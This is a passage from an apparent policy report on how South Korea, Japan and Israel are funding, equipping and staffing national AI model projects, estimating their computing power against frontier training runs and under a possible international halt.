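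Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open-weight model from outside China. It was well ahead of the two strongest American ones, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from Thinking Machines, a start-up that had raised $2 billion in its first funding round. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that neither company's main business is training open-weight models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the best American developers.

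The July preview of Motif 3 scored 44, the same as DeepSeek's V4 Pro but still behind two other Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Motif said the preview ranked 11th among all models, open and closed, and estimated that the company was three to five months behind the global leaders.

Other evidence suggests the gap is wider. Opper's *Motif 3*, a page that republishes results from Artificial Analysis, ranks the finished model 108th of 524. The two rankings may count versions of the same model differently, and companies have released stronger models since July. Opper also lists scores of 83% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 31% on GDPval, which tests professional work. Comparing Motif 3's score of 47 with those of the newest closed models would be misleading, because Artificial Analysis has changed its tests. The score comes from version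 4.1.1 of the index, and *Motif 3 (Beta) 智能、性能与价格分析* already refers to version 5.0.1.

### Following cheaply

Motif 3 is strong evidence that a small team can now follow the frontier at little cost. Kan and colleagues conclude that every major state could afford a model like it. The computing costs less than a fighter jet, and all five countries have more than 768 good chips. But chips are evidently not enough. Sarvam had 4,096 H100s, more than twice Motif's computing power, but it compares its best model with gpt-oss-120B. Motif started later, when more methods had been published, and its parent company specialises in software that makes large clusters run efficiently.

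Motif 3 is much weaker evidence that a small team could reach the frontier. Motif had the advantages of following others, such as being able to read how Chinese developers had built their models. Its $15 million did not pay for the far more expensive experiments behind those methods, and training from fresh weights does not rule out distillation. Motif 3 also scored below the best Chinese open-weight models, so it is not an example of a small team overtaking the leaders.

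Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, said his company had proved that Korea could develop a model of global frontier quality with technical skill and without large amounts of capital. But in October 2026 the second vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, said that 1,000 GPUs for each team were too few to keep up with frontier models. Ryu is probably right as long as the leading developers keep improving their models. Under a halt, though, a method like Motif's could bring a holdout close to the frontier.

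### Why the best scorer lost

The government eliminated Motif on August 18, 2026, five days after Artificial Analysis' scores became known. It later published the totals, which appear in ZDNet Korea's *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026).

| Team | Model | Artificial Analysis score | Contest total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 69.9 |
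| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |

Motif filed an objection, complaining that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the contest, as Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. But the index was worth 25 points of the total, and a quarter of 16 is four, so the ministry seems to have scaled the scores in proportion. A test run by a government agency supplied the other 15 benchmark points. Under these rules, even a very large lead in ability earned few points.

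Motif came last in the other two categories, losing more than that lead. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports that the gap between first and fourth place was 2.4 points in the expert reviews and 5 points in the user tests. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, so the user tests alone could have decided the outcome. The 185 members of the public who took part controlled only ten points, and Ryu said their ratings did not change the result.

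Kan and colleagues think the government made a serious mistake. None of the user testing was blind, so testers may have favoured famous companies. Ten experts graded the teams on criteria that favour large firms, such as future plans and effects on the wider industry. Kan and colleagues also heard that some experts feared foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad. They find this fear odd because the contest requires every team to publish its technical components.

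At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis checked whether Motif had tuned its model to the benchmarks, which could have justified dropping it, and found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting. The ministry defended its decision by saying that the contest is meant to produce models people will use, and that the teams had agreed to the scoring in advance. Producing useful models is a reasonable aim for industrial policy, and high benchmark scores do not guarantee a useful product. But the results of a contest with that aim are a poor guide to how close South Korea could get to the frontier if it tried. The government dropped Motif even though it had done the most with its chips, and Kan and colleagues warn that the company may have to move abroad to find money and computing.

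### A second programme for the frontier

The three remaining teams get about 1,000 B200s each for the second half of 2026. At 40% utilisation, each team could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those six months. That is 1.5 times the compute Motif had, but only 3% of the compute used to train Grok 4. The government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

By then the contest will no longer be South Korea's most ambitious AI project. Officials say competition in AI changed in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. On August 27 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether rules written a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changes every three to six months. His ministry then planned a separate "frontier AI" project, to start in March 2027. Ryu told reporters that the contest had also stigmatized the companies it eliminated (Nam, 2026, *Korea to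 launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

The state would put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into the new project, ten times the contest's whole budget. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after the B200. The other 800 billion won would buy about a trillion tokens of data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. On December 2, 2026, parliament passed a budget that includes 4.6 trillion won for the chips, data and researchers, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

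According to Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin GPU is about four times as fast as an H100 with 16-bit numbers and nearly nine times as fast with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 Rubin GPUs could repeat Grok 4's training in between five and a half months and a year. The budget is about $285,000 per GPU, so it probably also covers servers and networks.

Companies that join must bring private money to match the state's. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the plan at 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, about $12 billion in total. If all of it went on GPUs at the same price, it would buy about 42,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in six weeks to three months. Nobody has yet committed the private share. The state hopes to earn back its share as an investment, so the Korea Development Bank must review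 it first.

The government has not decided who will build the model. It first planned to give the work to the contest's two finalists. Bae explained that giving 10,000 GPUs to companies chosen for a 1,000-GPU programme would have looked like favouritism, 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The ministry therefore plans an open call that start-ups can also enter, and may set up a new company to hold the investment. It expects to choose the recipients around February 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

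*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two Korean academics who doubt that the country needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, leaving little reason to continue the older project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, since next year's frontier will differ from today's. For a possible holdout, the change of method matters more than the overlap, because the contest spread chips over several teams to build up an industry, while the new project would concentrate them on one effort, as a holdout would have to.

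### Chips in use, chips paid for and chips announced

South Korea's public stock of chips was small until recently. In April 2025 the government could draw on 1,166 advanced GPUs from its existing programmes and planned to rent 2,600 more from companies, according to 관계부처 합동's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025). The government also planned to acquire 10,000 GPUs by the end of that year and to open a supercomputer with 8,500 in the first half of 2026.

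The targets then grew quickly. In October 2025 Bae promised 200,000 GPUs within five years, according to Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025). Later that month Nvidia announced it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000. Up to 50,000 were for the government, about 50,000 each for Samsung, SK Group and the carmaker Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver. If all were as fast as B200s, they would equal nearly 600,000 H100s, more than a quarter of China's current stock, and could repeat Grok 4's training in under a month. But Samsung wants its share mainly for chipmaking and Hyundai for cars and robots, so only a national emergency would bring all the GPUs together for one training run.

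A far larger plan followed in July 2026. It would cost $919 billion, about half of South Korea's yearly economic output, and calls for 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. In the first phase, SK Group would build 5 gigawatts, the energy and retail group GS would build 2.4, and Naver would build 1, which is about the size of the New Carlisle data centre.

The table separates these plans by how far they have got. The last column is calculated assuming 40% utilisation and, where only electrical power is known, the same computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2.

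| Project | Stage in early December 2026 | Size | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, third round | Allotted for the second half of 2026 | About 3,000 B200s | Six years |
| Frontier AI project | State share in the 2027 budget | 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs | Five and a half months to a year |
| Nvidia's 2025 supply plan | Announced, with deliveries over several years | More than 260,000 GPUs | Under a month, at B200 speed |
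| Naver's Rubin order | Company commitment | 200 megawatts | Two months |
| SK Group's Rubin order | Company commitment | 2,000 megawatts | Under a week |
| Rest of the first phase | Announced | 6,200 megawatts | Two days |

These projects may overlap, because some of the chips in Nvidia's plan could go into the new data centres. The times in the last three rows could be too short if the announced power includes cooling, or too long because Rubin chips do more computing per megawatt than those in Colossus 2.

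Kan and colleagues found three active sites with a combined planned capacity of 4.4 gigawatts, and they consider the timetable aggressive but achievable. President Lee Jae-myung treats the project as his legacy, and regulation is favourable. But SK Group and Naver have committed to Nvidia systems for only 2.2 gigawatts, about a quarter of the first phase. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the country must also secure power lines and water for the data centres.

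Kan and colleagues expect the owners to sell much of this computing to OpenAI or Anthropic, though they don't estimate how much. Korean companies would still own the buildings, which would give Seoul more control than India would have over Google's site in Visakhapatnam. Kan and colleagues point out that South Korea could greatly expand its own AI programme if necessary. If it completed the first phase and took every chip for itself, it would have the equivalent of more than ten million H100s, about five times what China has now. But if a halt began before 2029, most of these chips would not yet have been delivered.

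### Korean chips and Nvidia's

South Korea has two well-known designers of AI chips, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which both concentrate on chips for running finished models. Kan and colleagues judge that the two companies are making progress but remain behind Nvidia and its American rival AMD in how many chips they have deployed, how mature their software is and how easily customers can buy their chips. The April 2025 plan nevertheless aimed for Korean chips to make up as much as half of a new national computing centre by 2030.

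Making AI chips domestically is more plausible in South Korea than in India or Russia. Samsung manufactures advanced processors, including Rebellions' chips, and both Samsung and SK Hynix make the high-bandwidth memory that China lacks. FuriosaAI, however, has relied on TSMC in Taiwan. South Korea could therefore produce an AI chip largely at home, but it would still need foreign factory equipment and years of software work before its developers could train a frontier model on it. The 2027 budget provides a combined 796 billion won for AI chips, data centre technology and AI for robots and factories, a fifth of what the state will spend on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs.

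For now the contest, the frontier project and the new data centres all depend on Nvidia. Kan and colleagues note that South Korea can pay for land, power and buildings but cannot guarantee access to the latest chips just by spending more. SK Telecom's planned site would use Vera Rubin systems with SK Hynix memory, but the public announcement includes no commitment to a fixed number of chips or to priority in the queue.

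Nvidia has reason to want governments that build their own models as customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of new computing capacity, and most of Nvidia's other large customers are designing chips to replace its products. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to refuse these governments on commercial grounds, but the American government could still forbid the sales.

### Researchers

South Korea has more teams with the right experience than India or Russia. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all trained language models from scratch before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Upstage and Motif then outscored both SK Telecom and LG on Artificial Analysis' index with models less than half the size. According to *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* (서, 2026), Bae cited Stanford University's AI Index 2026, which counted eight notable South Korean models in 2025, behind only the United States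 and China.

The teams are small, and none has carried out a training run on the scale of Grok 4's. Little of the new money goes towards fixing this. The 2027 budget proposal set aside 25 billion won for a programme to train frontier AI specialists, less than a hundredth of the sum for Nvidia chips. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), told 김 that the country should also support young researchers who might open new directions while it tries to catch up. To remedy the shortage faster, Ko proposed bringing retired AI experts back as mentors in universities and small companies.

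### What third place means

South Korea's official goal is to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The government's action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, lists twelve areas of work towards this goal, including computing, research talent, models, culture, defence and public services. South Korea already ranks third in Stanford's count of notable models, though it could keep that rank and still be far behind the first two.

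The frontier project has a more precise target. Asked whether the government was aiming too high, Ryu said it would be unrealistic to compete as an equal with American companies, but he thought South Korea could come close to China's best models with 5 trillion won from the state and a similar private investment (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The ministry has also stated a bolder target of surpassing the open-weight models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba (박, 2026, *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*).

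Security is a large part of the motive. Bae calls frontier AI a national strategic asset and expects the gap between countries with it and those without it to widen. He has also cited cyberattacks as a reason for the project. Dependence on foreign models is already a practical concern. Bae acknowledged in September that many Korean workplaces use Chinese open-weight models, and Kan and colleagues report that the American government temporarily banned Claude Fable 5 and delayed some of OpenAI's models.

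These aims do not require superintelligence, and the spending is consistent with South Korea wanting to be a strong follower. The 2027 budget raises the science ministry's AI spending by about 85%, to 9.4 trillion won ($7 billion), but only half of that is for a top-tier model. A halt that stopped China would also stop Ryu's target from advancing. South Korea could then reach it with chips it has already budgeted for, if Nvidia delivered them in time, and would have to decide whether to stop there.

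## How Japan is building a model through an industrial consortium

Japan has asked some of its largest companies to build a model together, whereas South Korea makes its developers compete for state support. The Japanese project, FRONTia, aims to build physical AI, which controls robots, vehicles and factory equipment. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) pays for it. Noetra, a new company majority-owned by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda, does most of the work.

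### One company with 44 investors

METI has committed up to ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over the five fiscal years to March 2031, almost five times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The first year accounts for ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion). The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* reports that only the first two years of funding are fixed, after which Noetra has to earn the money. Under METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), outside experts check Noetra's progress every quarter and review it more fully every six months. They must also approve the next year's plan before the ministry requests the money and again before it pays.

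The money passes through NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research. NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画* explains that a globally competitive model needs more GPUs than any private Japanese company could buy alone, so the state commissions the whole project instead of subsidising part of it.

Noetra has 44 investors, including banks, steelmakers, insurers and the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa. AIST, a national research institute, runs a separate programme of exploratory research. According to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), Noetra will work with 13 research institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge, and AIST will feed the results into its models.

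The companies' main contribution is data from their factories and machines, which nobody can collect from the web. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that this is also the project's weak point, because each company treats its data as a trade secret and may not want to store it with its competitors' data. Companies that do share their data may expect Noetra to favour their own products, which could result in a model that is "optimal for no one". If the government wanted the strongest possible general model, it would probably have to overrule its industrial partners.

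Noetra must supply the weights of at least one model every fiscal year. NVIDIA (2026) calls the models open, but NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* provides for their release only within Japan. Foreign developers may therefore find them harder to get than Chinese open-weight models, although any Japanese company that uses them could leak a copy.

### The data centre planned for 2028

Noetra plans to build a data centre in the city of Sakai with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and 140 megawatts of capacity. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. Until then, Noetra will use computing power from Japanese providers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* puts the cost of the 382 racks of GPUs at $1.9 billion to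 $2.7 billion, so the first year's funding would roughly cover the racks but not the building.

The site would have about 240,000 H100-equivalents if each Rubin GPU counts as nearly nine H100s, the 8-bit ratio used for South Korea's frontier project. At the 16-bit ratio of about four, it would have 110,000.

IDC reports that the site will have at least 30 times the 8-bit computing power of ABCI 3.0, which it calls Japan's leading AI computing platform. If the site's figure of 240,000 H100-equivalents is right, ABCI 3.0 has at most about 8,000. The table compares both with other sites. Its last column assumes 40% utilisation and uses the 8-bit ratio for Rubin chips. With the 16-bit ratio, Noetra's site would need more than four months.

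| Site or project | Stage in late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | Operating | At most 8,000 | At least five years |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Operating | 81,000 | Six months |
| Frontier AI project, South Korea | State share in the 2027 budget | 88,000 | Five and a half months |
| Noetra, Japan | Planned for June 2028 | 240,000 | Two months |
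| Colossus 2, United States | Operating | 1.2 million | Under two weeks |

Noetra's site would have a fifth of the computing power that Colossus 2 has today. If growth was steady, the world's largest data centre reached the site's size, 240,000 H100-equivalents, around July 2025, about three years before the site would open. If the computing power of the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will be more than 30 times that of Noetra's site in June 2028.

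The plan looks more serious when compared with the clusters that train today's best models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang wrote that the company had trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. 今泉 (2026), in *AGI一歩手前のAstraは1,400本のラックスケールシステムGB200 NVL72でトレーニング（想像図あり）。AIデータセンター・インフラ案件として世界最高峰*, writes that these fill about 1,400 racks, against fewer than 400 for Noetra. But the chips in Noetra's racks are a generation newer. If a Grace Blackwell chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, OpenAI's cluster had about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost the same as Noetra's site by the 8-bit measure and twice as many by the 16-bit measure.

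In mid-2028, Japan could have a single cluster comparable to the one that produced one of the strongest models of 2026. If a halt had frozen the frontier by then, that would be enough for a serious attempt to match it. But Noetra would have to use the same cluster for its experiments and its final training runs, while OpenAI had other computers for experiments.

Most of this computing power is still only planned. Japan has other AI computers, including one with Nvidia's Blackwell chips that SoftBank announced in 2024, but private companies own many of them. IDC reports that FRONTia's first-year funding equals more than half of the Japanese market for AI infrastructure in 2025, so that market must have been smaller than $4.8 billion. That sum would buy about 150,000 H100s at the 2025 price, but the number of chips Japan bought that year must be lower, since the market also includes servers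 and storage.

Nvidia supplies the processors, racks and network, so the project depends on American export permission as much as South Korea's does. If a halt began before 2028, the building would probably still be unfinished.

### A model with a trillion parameters

Noetra's partners want to build a model with about a trillion parameters, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April, citing Nikkei Asia. Nobody has published a date for it. Nvidia expects the data centre to support training at that scale "as the AI factory expands", which suggests a date in the second half of 2028 or later.

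The official schedule describes the models' abilities instead of their size. In the fiscal year ending in March 2027, Noetra will start with a reasoning model that understands Japanese well and follows instructions. By fiscal 2028, it plans to have a model that handles text, images, video and audio together. By fiscal 2030, it wants one that also understands space and the physical properties of objects, which it calls "Real-world Native AI".

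A trillion parameters would not be remarkable by then. Microsoft already had a model of that size in June 2026, which the Microsoft AI Team's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes. It uses 35 billion parameters at a time. With the rule of thumb introduced for India's models, and an assumed 20 trillion tokens, pre-training such a model takes:

6 × 35 billion × 20 trillion = 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Noetra's planned site could do this in 12 to 27 hours at 40% utilisation. Even ABCI, at its upper estimate, could do it in about two weeks. So Japan doesn't need to wait until 2028 for a trillion-parameter model. The larger site would mainly be useful for training on video and sensor data, for models that use more of their parameters at once, and for experiments.

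Noetra's supplier, Nvidia, may also finish a trillion-parameter model before Noetra does. Nvidia is developing an open model of that size, Nemotron 4, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). Japanese companies could adapt Nemotron 4 instead of Noetra's model, unless they needed one that no foreign supplier could withdraw.

### Sarashina, PLaMo and Sakana's borrowed models

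The largest of the well-known Japanese models is Sarashina, which has 460 billion parameters. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, completed it in the fiscal year that ended in March 2025. Hironobu Tamba, who then ran SB Intuitions and now runs Noetra, explains in SoftBank's *Sovereign AI as a growth driver* that Sarashina is mainly a "teacher". SB Intuitions distilled it into a model with 70 billion parameters that is faster and cheaper to run. Tamba planned to combine several specialized models of that size and train them further into a new teacher with about a trillion parameters.

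One reason Tamba gives is that a company learning from foreign teacher models can suddenly lose its freedom to develop models if a licence or regulation changes. If a halt stopped new Chinese releases, Japan would be better placed than Russia's T-Bank because it would still have its own teacher model. The advantage is modest if that teacher is weak, and Tamba admits that SoftBank's employees, who were used to ChatGPT and Gemini, gave the small model "tough" reviews at first.

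Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, also trained its PLaMo models from scratch. In June 2026 it released PLaMo 3.0 Prime, which costs less than half as much as comparable models from OpenAI and others, according to Asia Times.

Sakana AI, a start-up founded in 2023 by two former Google researchers and a business executive, has instead built on other companies' models. Its Fugu service sends parts of a task to several of them and combines their answers. Sakana claims that Fugu beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in some applications, but one assessment found it up to five times as expensive as Claude Opus 4.8, and it is much slower. In November 2026 Sakana announced Namazu Small, a model with 30 billion parameters. 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026) reports that it scored higher on average across a set of tests than an Nvidia model four times its size. But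 Sakana started from the weights of a smaller Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Nano, so the model would have failed South Korea's rule against foreign weights.

All these performance claims come from the developers, so they are weak evidence of how far Japan is from the frontier. Outside evidence suggests that Japan trails South Korea. Stanford University's count of notable models in 2025 put South Korea third with eight, so Japan had at most eight. METI's first goal for Noetra is to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use, which suggests that neither Sarashina nor PLaMo has done so.

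### Borrowed engineers

Few people in Japan can build a foundation model from scratch, according to IDC, and Noetra has gathered several of them. Besides Tamba, it has Daisuke Okanohara, the chief executive of Preferred Networks, who leads model development. Preferred Networks announced in *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) that engineers from its PLaMo team, including the team's leader, Daisuke Tanaka, are joining on secondment.

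IDC concludes that the project is technically sound. That seems right for a model that follows published methods, since South Korea's Motif did well with fewer than 30 people. But Noetra has borrowed these engineers from two of the country's most experienced teams, which leaves fewer to work on PLaMo and Sarashina. None of the engineers has led a training run as large as the new site would allow.

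The Japanese government has tried to increase the number of people who can build AI models. Since February 2024, its GENIAC programme has helped Japanese developers pay for computing. Developers in the first round had to agree to share what they learned. More than 300 people gained experience building models in that round, according to METI's *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の現状と今後* (2025). Most would still need practice with much larger clusters before they could work on a frontier model.

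### Rapidus and American consent

Japan is also trying to make its own advanced processors. Rapidus, a state-backed company, is building a plant in Hokkaido for 2-nanometre chips, which would be far ahead of anything Russia, India or China can make. In July 2025 it announced its first working prototypes of 2-nanometre transistors, and it planned to begin mass production in 2027. Making large numbers of chips with few defects is much harder than making prototypes, and even on schedule, Rapidus could not have supplied the chips for Noetra's first models.

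Rapidus developed its chipmaking process with the American company IBM, and its chip-printing machines come from the Dutch company ASML, the only manufacturer of the type it needs. One of its two state-funded projects has the words "Based on Japan–U.S. Collaboration" in its title, Semiconductor Digest reported in April 2025. METI's *半導体政策の動向* (2025) describes a joint project with the United States as the way for Japan to acquire next-generation chip technology.

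Rapidus therefore could not supply AI chips for long without American consent. It might keep running its existing machines, but it would eventually need foreign parts and maintenance. American export rules can also apply to goods made abroad with American technology. NEDO warns more generally, in its plan for FRONTia, that foreign governments' trade controls could determine whether Japanese companies have any market for general models. Japan could threaten to retaliate, because chip factories elsewhere depend on Japanese materials and equipment, but that would not replace what Rapidus lost.

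A factory would also need AI chip designs. Preferred Networks designs its own AI processors, MN-Core, and expects a new generation in 2027. It plans to test them with Toyota in robots that need quick answers from a finished model, a much easier task than training a frontier model across tens of thousands of chips. A chip for training would probably also need high-bandwidth memory from a South Korean or American firm. With American help, Rapidus could make Japan a stronger AI power in the 2030s, but it would be of little use for defying a coalition that included the United States.

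### Robots as a first use

Most descriptions of FRONTia suggest that it has little to do with superintelligence. Asia Times reports that Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI, and The Next Web calls the project a narrower bet on putting intelligence into machines that Japan already knows how to make. METI wants Japanese companies to win over 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040, and it will judge the project partly by how many companies use the model. 凤凰网, citing Nikkei, reports that Japan chose this route because it finds it increasingly hard to catch up with American and Chinese companies in the most advanced AI, such as models for cyber defence.

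Tamba makes the same point more urgently in The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, where he presents robots as Japan's last chance to matter in AI. Japan has close to 70% of the industrial robot market, so focusing on robots makes commercial sense even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

The technical plan, however, starts with general AI. NEDO plans first to develop a model with knowledge, logical reasoning and the ability to follow instructions, which it describes as common to a wide range of uses. Images, sound and the physical world come later. For now, NEDO expects to measure progress with existing benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, like those other developers use for language models. By March 2029 it wants a model that can also produce artificial training data for other models, which would make it a teacher in Tamba's sense.

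If Japan changed its aim, it could therefore keep the basic model, the engineers and the data centre. It would lose some of the work on robots and sensors and have to add what the leading laboratories concentrate on, especially programming and research. MIRI worries most about AI that can automate AI research, and none of FRONTia's development items mentions it. The focus on robots makes the project less dangerous in the near term but doesn't make the underlying model narrow.

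The government's motives could shift too. Tamba fears that a change in foreign law could stop a Japanese production line that depends on a foreign model. Preferred Networks is working with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the country's largest defence contractor, on AI for national security. Similar concerns led South Korea to move from a modest contest towards a frontier project within months. Japan could do the same, but it would first have to persuade reviewers and shareholders who joined a project about factories.

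A halt would affect FRONTia even if Japan wanted only better robots. The trillion-parameter run calculated above would use about four times as much computing as MIRI's cap allows. Noetra could not easily claim the exemption for narrow systems, because its model would have to reason about almost anything before it could control a robot. Japan would then have a commercial reason to ask for a higher cap or an exception, and 44 large companies and organisations would have money at stake in the decision.

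## How Israel pairs research talent with rented computing

Israel rents its national supercomputer from Nebius, the Dutch company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, whereas Japan wants Japanese companies to run its own. The Israeli state pays about a third of the cost, and companies and universities can use some of the chips at a discount. Israel's researchers are a greater strength than its computing, but many of them work for companies that get their money or computing from abroad.

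### A tender that Google did not think worthwhile

The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that supports high-tech research, first approached the government's cloud providers, Google and Amazon, about a supercomputer. Globes' *Amazon, Google Israel supercomputer talks fail* reported in December 2024 that Google did not expect the project to be profitable and that Amazon apparently competed without success, but Calcalist's *Nebius to build Israel’s AI supercomputer* reports that both companies withdrew.

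The Authority then asked other companies to bid. It wanted at least 1,000 advanced chips from Nvidia, Intel or AMD, and offered a grant of NIS 160 million towards bids of up to NIS 290 million. It received four proposals and chose Nebius in May 2025. Nebius offered a larger machine that would cost more than NIS 500 million ($140 million), but the grant stayed the same. The state's share therefore fell from at least 55% to less than a third.

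The size of the machine is uncertain. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer* (2025) gives its capacity as 16,000 petaflops, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, four times the minimum in the tender. BeBeez noted that this figure means little unless the numerical precision is also given. Globes' *Nebius to build Israel's national supercomputer* reports that Nebius offered 4,000 Nvidia B200s, which would reach roughly 16,000 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and equal 8,000 to 9,000 H100s. But if the minimum was 1,000 chips as fast as an H100, four times that would be only 4,000 H100s. Even the higher estimate would only about match the computing power of Japan's ABCI 3.0.

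### Who may use the 1,000 discounted chips

The Israel Innovation Authority began taking applications in January 2026 for 1,000 B200 chips, which it will allocate over several years. According to its *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026), 70% of the supply goes to high-tech companies training models and 30% to basic research. Companies must ask for at least 16 chips and academic groups for at least eight, for one to six months. If too many apply, the Authority favours projects with new technology and good business prospects.

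If one project received all 1,000 chips and used them at 40% utilisation, it could perform:

1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

It would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days, but would need nearly 18 years to repeat Grok 4's training. Even the smallest allotment, eight B200s, would matter under a halt, because it equals about 18 H100s, slightly more than MIRI would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

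The companies' share is 700 chips, almost as many as the 768 that South Korea's Motif used to train Motif 3 in about five months. Israel could therefore attempt a model of that quality by giving the whole share to one good team for six months. The programme instead spreads the chips among many applicants.

The Authority says the machine lets Israelis train large models "without reliance on foreign infrastructure". The machine is in Israel, but its owner and chips are foreign. Volozh is an Israeli citizen and Israeli managers run Nebius, but the company is Dutch and trades on Nasdaq in the United States. Israel could seize the machine in an emergency, but it would have to run it without Nebius and probably without new parts from Nvidia.

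### Private computing in Israel

The largest private machines also belong to foreign companies. Nvidia runs a supercomputer in Israel, Israel-1, which as of the end of 2024 it reserved for its own work. Oracle had the country's biggest data centre for local cloud services, in premises it leased in Jerusalem, according to Globes' *Oracle eager to build Israel's supercomputer*. The government could take over these sites too, but seizing Nvidia's computer would be especially damaging for a country that hopes to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's chips.

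Israeli companies may soon own more chips. The government wants data centre firms such as Mega Or and Shonfeld Data Services to buy up to 60,000 for industry, as Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reported in August 2026. These would be easier for the state to commandeer than rented computing, but only once Nvidia had delivered them.

Israel and the United States are also discussing Project Spire, a research site in the western Negev desert. JBizNews' *Israel attempts an AI catch-up revolution* describes plans for large server facilities, model training, dedicated energy systems, chip design and perhaps a chip factory, with the security standards of an American military base. Israel would lease the land for American use. Spire could give Israeli engineers experience of much larger training runs, but it would be a poor site for a project that Washington opposed.

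### From 4,000 chips to 100,000

The National AI Directorate, a new unit in the prime minister's office, wants to buy up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips over several years. At $135,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $13.5 billion, more than ten times the directorate's 2026 budget of NIS 3 billion. Officials in the directorate and the finance ministry would reportedly settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more chips for government and universities, and leave the rest to private companies.

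The table assumes that all the new chips are Vera Rubins and that one project uses each group of chips at 40% utilisation. The shorter times are for 8-bit numbers and the longer ones for 16-bit.

| Chips | Stage in 2026 | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s at a discount | On offer since January | Nearly 18 years |
| 4,000 B200s, the whole Nebius machine | In use, according to Globes | More than four years |
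| 3,000–6,000 for government and universities | Under discussion in August | Nine months to more than three years |
| 60,000 for industry | The state hopes private companies will buy them | One to two months |
| 100,000 | The directorate's aim | Two to five weeks |

The full 100,000 chips would equal between 400,000 and 880,000 H100s, a fifth to nearly half of what China has now. That would make Israel a serious contender on computing alone, but the likely public purchase would be too small to do so.

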